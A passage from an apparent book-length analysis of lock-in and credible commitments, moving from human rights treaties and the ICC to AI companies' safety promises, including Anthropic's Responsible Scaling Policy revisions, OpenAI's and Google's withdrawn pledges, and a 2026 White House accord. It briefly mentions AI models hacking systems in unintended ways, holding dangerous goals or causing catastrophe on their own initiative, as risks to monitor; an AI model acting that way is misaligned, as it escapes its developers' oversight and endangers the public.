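One response is that the UN treaties were too weak to be a fair test. Suppose a treaty has only a 1 in 20 chance of restraining a bad successor, and that a democracy loses 0.05 by signing and an autocracy loses 0.5. With the earlier values of q and h, the expected benefit is 0.1 for the established democracy and 1.5 for each of the others. All three sign, so we can't tell from the list of members which governments fear a bad successor.

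Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, therefore measured how demanding each institution was. They scored 57 international organisations and 36 treaties from 0 to 10, with one point for each feature such as regular reporting, an enforcement mechanism or a requirement that members be democracies. The League of Arab States scored 2, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe scored 8. They then followed 173 countries from 1945 to 2000 and counted a country as democratising if it had moved clearly towards democracy in the previous five years.

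Democratising countries were no more likely than others to join human rights institutions in general, but the ones they joined imposed about twice the sovereignty costs of those other countries joined. The effect was over 70 per cent for organisations and about 30 per cent for treaties. The effect remained when Hafner-Burton and colleagues controlled for national wealth, foreign aid and each country's existing human rights record.

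Lock-in is only one of three explanations that they offer. A new democracy might also join a demanding institution to reassure its citizens and foreign investors about the present government, or because established democracies reward it for joining. The European Union, for example, all but requires applicants to join various human rights institutions before it admits them. In the formula, a reward of this kind adds a term b to the left-hand side:

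(q × e × h) + b > s

A government that does not fear its successors might join for b alone. Hafner-Burton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe these motives directly, and all three predict the same choices.

*Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* objects that their index puts NATO in the same group as the European Court of Human Rights and gives every feature equal weight. Its simpler test is whether and when a country accepted the authority of a human rights court. The data cover 41 European countries from 1950 to 1998 and 29 countries in the Americas from 1969 to 2004.

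The Inter-American Court provides some of the best evidence for lock-in theory. No firmly autocratic government accepted its jurisdiction, and many countries accepted it soon after becoming democratic. The most democratic countries were much less likely to accept, and the United States and Canada never have. In Europe, countries in the middle of the democracy scale were also the most likely to accept, but the most democratic countries were only slightly less likely to, because so many established democracies had joined early. It is unclear whether a recent move towards democracy made acceptance more likely in Europe, because most of its new democracies appeared in the 1990s, just as accepting the European court's jurisdiction was becoming compulsory for all members.

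The same study compares both courts with the UN covenant. Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania all ratified the covenant under communist rule, but accepted the European Court only after communism fell. The covenant and the European Convention contain nearly identical rights, so the communist governments seem to have been avoiding the court rather than the promises.

### Who joined the International Criminal Court

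The International Criminal Court, or ICC, can try individuals, including heads of state, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It acts only when a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute such crimes itself. More than 100 countries joined within about a decade of the first ratification in 1999. They included several with recent civil wars, whose leaders were the most likely to be tried.

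Simmons and Danner argue in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010) that some of these governments joined because of that risk. A government fighting a civil war may want to promise that it will stop attacking civilians, but rebels and the public have little reason to believe it, since atrocities can bring a short-term military advantage. Joining the ICC makes the promise riskier to break. A democracy with working courts and a free press has other ways to make its promise believable, so it gains less from joining.

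Simmons and Danner identified countries with a civil war since 1990, counting any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. They used ratings from Freedom House, an American research organisation, to judge how far each country's institutions could hold its leaders to account. They found that autocracies with recent civil wars and peaceful countries with accountable governments joined most readily, while democracies with recent civil wars were more reluctant.

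This theory differs from Moravcsik's, and in one respect the finding goes against his. These governments wanted to convince people about their own conduct, whereas the new democracies of 1950 wanted to restrain their successors. Lock-in theory expects autocracies to avoid strong courts because they would give up so much sovereignty by joining. If Simmons and Danner are right, some violent autocracies gain enough from being believed to accept that loss.

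Such governments may also have hoped that the court would prosecute their enemies. Uganda, for example, referred the crimes of a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, to the ICC. Simmons and Danner reply that the treaty lets a government refer only a whole conflict, and that the prosecutor quickly announced an investigation of all crimes in northern Uganda, whoever had committed them. But they note that governments can withhold evidence and keep witnesses from travelling, so a government might still expect the rebels to fare worse. The official record does not settle the matter, because many of these countries ratified the treaty with almost no public debate.

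Chapman and Chaudoin, in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, dispute the finding itself. In their analysis, peaceful democracies were the most likely to join, while non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended to stay out. The two studies agree that peaceful, accountable countries join readily, which is unsurprising because these countries expect the court to require little of them. They would probably have behaved well without the court, and this selection effect makes their later good behaviour poor evidence that it restrained anyone.

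### The right to bind other people

Elster later argued that constitution-makers mostly bind other people, and lock-in theory sees leaders as doing the same. Lock-in therefore raises the same legitimacy problem as any rule that binds people who never agreed to it. Moravcsik is frank about this, and quotes the political scientist Terry Moe's description of institutions as "weapons of coercion and redistribution". Lock-in can also serve illiberal ends. One of Moravcsik's examples is the Holy Alliance, through which conservative monarchs in the nineteenth century tried to stop liberalism from spreading at home and abroad.

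Elster's second doubt is that a constitution may not bind a society at all, because nobody outside the society can enforce it. An international court partly answers this objection, although a state can still leave.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), questions whether the comparison with Ulysses works even when people bind themselves. He contrasts someone who hands over their car keys before a party, knowing that drink will impair their judgement, with a woman who has long been torn between rival religious beliefs. One day she settles on a personal God, locks up her theology books and tells a friend never to return the key. Months later her doubts come back and she asks for it. If the friend refuses, he is siding with her earlier opinion against her later one rather than protecting her reason from a passing weakness, and the earlier opinion's only advantage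 is that it came first.

Waldron thinks that constitutional rights are usually like the locked library. Citizens disagree, in good faith and when sober, about what free speech or a fair trial requires. Entrenching one answer lets the side that held power at the time win an argument that is still going on. Some British objections in 1950 were of this kind. Jowitt complained that the Convention would stop a future government from detaining people without trial in an emergency, a question on which democrats disagree.

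Holmes asked why a framework two centuries old should bind the living, and answered that some rules make later choices possible, much as grammar makes it possible to say things. A majority that cancels elections or silences its critics takes away the next majority's chance to correct it, so a rule against doing so protects later voters more than it restricts them. The Convention's drafters partly followed this idea by leaving out the most disputed social and economic rights, so that neither socialists nor conservatives would find their programmes banned. But Holmes's answer covers only part of what a human rights court does. Judges still have to decide hard cases about privacy or punishment, and Waldron points out that when judges disagree, they also settle the matter by voting.

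The Convention's supporters can also point out that it bound the governments that wrote it. Unlike a rule that takes effect only after its makers have left office, it exposed France's ministers to the same judges as their successors, provided that France accepted the court. The successors still have not consented, but the makers have a reason not to write rules they would find intolerable themselves.

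The argument about timing also supports binding rules for irreversible decisions. If a company's current leaders publicly release the code and trained weights of a dangerous model, they decide for all their successors, including those who would have decided differently. A rule requiring an outside body's consent before such a release keeps the question open for longer than letting the leaders decide alone. Waldron's objection is stronger against a rule that permanently fixes the content of a safety test, because later leaders will know more about both the models and the tests.

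### Founders who expect to stay

The founders of an AI company can be in much the same position as the ministers of a new democracy. They may trust themselves with a powerful model but not the people who could replace them, such as investors who want faster releases or a buyer with no interest in safety. Suppose e is again 0.5 and h is 100, and a binding safety rule would take away freedom the founders value at 10. Founders who are about to sell most of their voting shares might put q at 0.4. The rule is worth 20 to them, more than the freedom they would lose, so they accept it.

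Founders who expect to stay in charge might put q at 0.05. The rule is then worth only 2.5, so they refuse, however much they care about safety. Lock-in theory therefore predicts that founders will bind their companies when they are about to lose control, for example before a large investment, a stock market listing or retirement. It gives little reason to expect founders who have kept most of the votes to accept a constraint. If they do, they are probably getting something else in return, such as investment, staff or goodwill from regulators.

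Founders can also write a rule that takes effect only when their share of the votes falls below, say, one third. Their own sovereignty cost is then close to zero, so even a q of 0.05 may be enough. Such a rule could be valuable protection against a later owner, but it does nothing for outsiders who worry about the founders themselves.

The theory also requires an outside body that shares the founders' aims and continues to share them. One of Moravcsik's general conditions for lock-in is that other governments broadly agree with the policy a government wants to protect. Mexico met this condition when it joined the North American Free Trade Agreement, because the United States and Canada were closer to the Mexican government's views on trade than Mexican protectionists were. The new democracies of 1950 could likewise expect other democracies to keep appointing judges. A company's founders usually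 have to choose the first guardians themselves and find a way to choose replacements that will still work when the founders are gone.

Founders could raise their own q by counting their future selves among the possible bad successors, but it is harder to doubt their own future judgement than someone else's. The politicians who argued for the European Court did not have to doubt themselves, because the people they feared belonged to other parties.

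## Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's founders accepted a constraint on themselves in September 2023, when the company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under lock-in theory, founders who are still running their company have little reason to do this. But the company gave up little sovereignty, because it could amend the policy whenever its board agreed. It has since done so eight times. No frontier safety policy is older, so its history is the longest record of how a company treats its own promise as the time to keep it approaches.

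### The promise to pause

The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft as a model's capabilities became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

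Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, because it did not yet know what safeguards models several generations away would need. The detailed commitments therefore covered models that needed fairly modest safeguards, while the commitments for models that might justify a long pause remained vague.

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that helps choose the company's directors, but the trustees could not veto a change. The 2023 text also said Anthropic might loosen its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments.

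### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Case-by-case arguments replace preset tests; longer gaps between full assessments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
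| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; the unilateral promise to pause goes |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic states that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff see unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

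On the web page where it logs these changes, Anthropic (2026) also lists four ways it fell short during the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one area were not set up to show that a model was below the danger threshold by the policy's safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic also replaced some tests named in the policy without amending it first.

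Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting a three-day delay that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It responded partly by relaxing the rules. Version 2.0 extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement to make informal estimates. Anthropic had sensible reasons: rushed tests were worse, and nobody knew how to calculate the margin reliably. But it did not need any outsider to agree with those reasons.

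Version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. That promise had made the blank levels less worrying. Anthropic now thought that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity.

Two months later, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated employees or by employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft, and that for biological weapons the greater danger was large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards. That argument may well be right, but the company made the decision alone, just when the stricter rule would have begun to constrain it.

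### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to a threshold for models that can do AI research. On 10 February it announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy that set the threshold.

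In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explains that it is dropping its commitment to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which include making strong arguments that a model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The promise to pause survives only in a short appendix of competitor-contingent commitments, which require a delay in certain competitive situations.

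Anthropic replaced the old promise with several duties to plan and report. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. It calls these "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report explaining whether its models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead.

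As an exception, both the board and the trust must approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway. This gives the trustees a veto over the most tempting excuse for going ahead. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the veto without the trustees' consent.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release.

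Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change in the post announcing its new policy. First, capability tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic says the American political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it doubted that any company could put the highest safeguards in place alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

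Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit, and an open retreat is more honest. Its argument for retreating is also serious. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. But Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected this situation to arise, and it concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

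The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic says that the need to meet ASL-3 led it to build better filters for blocking dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, and that it did so at reasonable cost. So Anthropic kept the promise while compliance was manageable and withdrew it before the most demanding requirements took effect, as the theory of temptation and exit cost predicts for a promise with a low exit cost. A clean compliance record therefore reveals little about a policy of this kind, because a company that foresees a demanding obligation can change the rule before breaking it.

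### Reaching the threshold

Some later amendments made the policy stricter. Since version 3.2, for example, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the trustees. Version 3.4 loosened a commitment on staff access. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, who could then object if the public version left out too much. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because the company has grown and some of the material is very sensitive.

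The definition of automated AI research has changed more than any other part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, twice the normal rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

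The July revision also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not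 been crossed. Because the estimate is so close to two, whether the threshold has been crossed depends heavily on how the company chooses to define and measure progress.

Then, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. The declaration counts against any suspicion that Anthropic had rewritten the definition in July to avoid meeting the threshold.

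Anthropic's 2023 policy required a pause if a model reached a new level without the matching safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, examine its models for dangerous goals, and report on its progress. It broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

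Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic still chose to slow down. It postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this and other voluntary steps as a first move towards the legal rules he wants, and hopes to "formalize" them over time.

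The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some time for safety. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would delay again, because the company chose the length and the date itself and could have changed its mind at any point. The same applies to the roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters by 6 October, almost three months before the target date. But Anthropic had set a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and reaching it did not require holding back a product.

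### The dispute over what Anthropic promised

Version 3.0 upset people who had thought the promise to pause was fixed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is among the critics who say that Anthropic staff had presented the policy as binding. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, included the rewrite in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays the list and Amodei's reply, which named decisions that had lost Anthropic money or time, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model. In Fearon's terms these losses are sunk costs, so they do not add to the penalty for abandoning a particular promise.

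Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defends the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and argues that the text had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, similarly responds that the policy was meant to evolve and to lead to regulation.

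The text supports Karnofsky on the power to amend, which was there from the beginning, but the claim about the warning is only partly right. The 2023 version allowed for loosening in an extreme emergency, a much narrower condition than rivals failing to match Anthropic's safeguards. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic warned more broadly that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk.

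The critics can also cite Anthropic's summary of version 2.0, which refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Hubinger defended such policies in his October 2023 essay *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and an employee who told a job candidate so would have been describing the policy accurately as it then stood. But the text never supported the further belief that Anthropic could not withdraw the promise. The documents cannot establish whether staff encouraged that belief in private conversations.

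Hubinger's point about regulation has better support. Anthropic says it hoped from the start that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform laws, and that governments would help with safeguards it could not manage alone. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic counts this as a success, though it is judging its own influence, and governments might have acted without it.

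If, as this defence holds, the promise was meant to constrain the company until the law did, it needed to last until then. But Anthropic lists slow government action among its reasons for dropping it. California's law requires a developer to follow its own published framework, but Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Calvin, that framework contains nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. So even where the law requires a company to keep its commitments, the company has some choice over which commitments the law covers.

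### OpenAI's compute and Google's weapons pledge

Anthropic announced and explained its changes, but a promise OpenAI made in July 2023 was much harder for outsiders to follow. OpenAI said it would spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, on making AI systems safe even if they are much smarter than people. A new team led by the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would do the work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

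The 20 per cent figure was less exact than it sounded, because OpenAI published neither the total nor a schedule. It could have provided most of the computing power in the fourth year and still kept its word. Outsiders could not have told a late start from a broken promise, and the public learned of the problem only because former employees talked. The main consequence for OpenAI of abandoning the promise was the loss of some of its best-known safety researchers and the publicity that followed.

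Google's pledge was easier to check. In June 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles. They included a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, wrote that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it.

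The pledge lasted more than six and a half years, and it had some value in that time because journalists and employees could quote it against any military contract. But the employees who had won it had no vote on its removal. Google's explanation was close to the one Anthropic gave a year later. Each company had made an unconditional promise when competition was weaker and cited competitors when withdrawing it.

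### Scoring sixteen companies

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, to make eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, to help people recognise AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

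*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what each company had disclosed about its conduct against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and most companies scored zero.

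These scores measure disclosure rather than behaviour. A company that guards its weights well may say little about how, since a detailed account would help thieves. The 17 per cent therefore probably understates how much security there was. In other areas, a company could score well by describing a practice that it follows badly. The 16 companies also differ a great deal, and some of the commitments fit a developer of frontier models much better than they fit Adobe or Salesforce. The study has no comparison group of companies that did not sign, so it cannot show whether signing changed anyone's conduct.

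The low scores still matter for a promise made to the public. The commitments came with no reporting format and no inspector, so outsiders could check whether a company had kept its word only if it disclosed what it had done. The companies disclosed too little for outsiders to check roughly half of what they had promised.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had, however, made the 2023 commitments.

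The accord has four layers of "controls and audits", which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length. In the first layer, internal controls, companies monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Many safety promises do not cover training. But this layer sets no capability threshold at which a company must act, and it does not require a company to delay or withdraw a model. In that respect it requires less than Anthropic's 2023 policy.

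The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed. Companies are to "empower" this team, but the accord gives it no specific power, such as the right to stop a launch. Its members would still work for the executives whose decisions they check.

The accord's third layer, and its most substantial addition, is an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose both. An auditor might also confirm that a company's controls work as designed when the design is too weak.

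The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes what they find. Like the risk committee at Naver, this committee would constrain the chief executive but not the company. The accord also has the companies meet regularly to agree on standards, so they would help decide what counts as compliance.

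The accord's wording is also weak. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) shows that the layers describe what companies "should" do, not what they will do. The final sentence is firmer, with the signatories declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", but the accord sets no deadline and no penalty for a company that does nothing. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as telling companies to "police yourselves".

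The accord is about as weak as a published company policy, because each firm can stop complying on its own and no one can sue it under the accord. Its advantage is that six firms signed the same list in front of the president, so a company that never appointed an auditor would look bad beside five that had. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". A law would give the promise an outside enforcer, but the accord does not commit anyone to support one.

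### What happened in the chemical industry

American chemical companies tried something similar after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The public blamed the whole industry, which hurt even careful firms. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members pledged to follow its principles and its codes for preventing pollution and accidents. In its early years the programme had no independent certification and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

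*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal data on toxic releases to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more for their size and line of business were more likely to join. The industry as a whole became cleaner over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join to improve their reputation and change very little.

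Responsible Care attracted firms with something to hide or repair, the reverse of the selection effect in human rights treaties, where many of the countries that joined would have behaved well anyway. A signature may therefore be a poor guide to whether a signatory behaves well or badly, and customers or officials who trust a company because it signed may be rewarding the wrong company.

The accord has an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in those years. The chemical association made outside certification mandatory in the 2000s, which suggests that it too had come to see unverified pledges as inadequate. But King and Lenox could identify the slow improvers only because a 1986 law made plants report their toxic releases to the government, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. Under the accord, by contrast, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's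 own board.

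## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Google and Anthropic both pointed to competitors when they withdrew unconditional promises. A developer can instead make a competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only while other relevant developers keep to the same standard, so that it does not have to hold back alone. But somebody has to find out what the rivals are doing.

### Two developers in a race

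Suppose developers A and B each choose between pacing, which leaves time for safety work, and racing. The payoffs below are invented and include only the developers' own gains.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 8 each | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 1 | 4 each |

A and B would both rather pace together than race together. But whatever B does, A does better by racing, getting 10 instead of 8 if B paces and 4 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so they both race and get 4 each.

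An unconditional promise from A to pace does not help, because B still prefers 10 to 8. B races, and A gets 1 for as long as it keeps its word. If A instead promises to pace only while B does, and can see what B is doing, B must choose between 8 if both pace and 4 if both race. This works only if B believes A, because once B is pacing, A could gain 2 by racing. B has the same temptation if it can race in secret.

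A penalty can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a developer that breaks the agreement loses 3 if it is caught, which happens with probability p. If it cheats while its rival paces, its expected payoff is 10 − 3p, compared with 8 if both pace, so cheating has no advantage once p reaches two thirds. If p is only one half, the expected payoff from cheating is 8.5 and the agreement fails. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker monitoring. With a penalty of 8, a one in four chance of detection would be enough.

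Each developer also has to expect the other to comply. Let p be 0.8, let r be the chance that the rival complies, and suppose nobody pays a penalty if both break the agreement. Pacing then has an average payoff of 8r + (1 − r), while racing has an average payoff of 7.6r + 4(1 − r). Pacing is better only if r is above about 0.88. A developer that was 85 per cent sure its rival would comply would still do better to race, even with a penalty and good monitoring in place.

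### One developer outside the agreement

Now developer C, which has signed nothing, enters the example and races. The example assumes that one racing rival does as much damage as before, so a member of the agreement gets 1 if it paces and 4 if it races, whatever the other member does. A member now gains 3 by breaking the agreement, instead of 2. At a detection rate of 0.8, the expected penalty is only 2.4, so both members break the agreement.

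A penalty of 5 would hold members to the agreement, but each would get 1 instead of the 4 it could have had. A developer that foresaw C's arrival would refuse to sign. Members therefore need a way either to bring C into the agreement or to leave it themselves.

A rival matters less the further it is behind the leaders. A company two years behind will not take their customers during a delay of a few months, and its models are probably less dangerous than theirs. A conditional promise must therefore specify which rivals count, who decides whether they are meeting the standard, and what the party making the promise may do if they aren't.

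### Escape clauses

When METR introduced frontier safety policies, its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) acknowledged that such policies could increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. It suggested a clause that would let a developer keep scaling up its models if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

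Holden Karnofsky's version, in the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, is looser. A developer may stop complying if someone who does not follow the same commitments is close to building more capable models. The clause does not require the developer to make any admission or look for alternatives, although a note to the primer includes sample wording similar to METR's, in which the developer would call the situation "dire" and seek the US government's views on its choices.

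METR's version makes the clause risky to use, because a chief executive who told officials that the company's own models were unsafe would invite regulation, and perhaps lawsuits if something later went wrong. That risk should discourage a company from using the clause merely because a competitor is doing well commercially. In both versions, though, the developer itself judges how dangerous its rivals are, and it has an obvious reason to overestimate that danger.

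One company's use of an escape clause can also trigger another's. If company A wrongly believes that company B is racing and uses its clause, B then has a rival that is racing, and B's own clause may apply. One company's mistake could therefore end restraint at all of them. Requiring companies to give notice and wait before using a clause would help, because B could use that time to show A that it was still complying.

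One critic of Anthropic's rewrite, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that if the original promise had always depended on other companies, the policy "could have said that directly". METR published suggested terms within days of Anthropic's first policy, so Anthropic could soon have added a broad clause if it had wanted one.

### Appendix A of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic wrote down its conditions in February 2026, when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and removed its unilateral promise to pause. The conditions take up about a page at the end of the policy, under the heading "Commitments Related to Competitors".

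| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
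| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. In the two situations that can require a delay, a competitor counts only if it has such a model or will soon develop one. The policy does not define "soon". A company whose model could help terrorists make a biological weapon but could not automate research would not count.

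The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a demanding standard for models past this threshold. Anthropic should show that the models do not make users or thieves significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even those backed by a leading state. It should show the same for malicious insiders, with precautions that cover its own chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. Joining a credible industry-wide safety regime could make this standard slightly easier to meet, because developers in it would not have to treat one another as potential thieves of their models.

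Anthropic alone, not a competitor or outside body, decides whether any of these situations has arisen. It accepts that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgement.

The default has also reversed. METR's clause binds a developer unless it has good reason to think that others are racing, whereas Appendix A leaves Anthropic free to proceed unless it has strong evidence that others are being careful, or clear evidence that they are far behind. Companies keep much of their safety and security work secret, so Anthropic will rarely have such evidence, and without it Anthropic may proceed.

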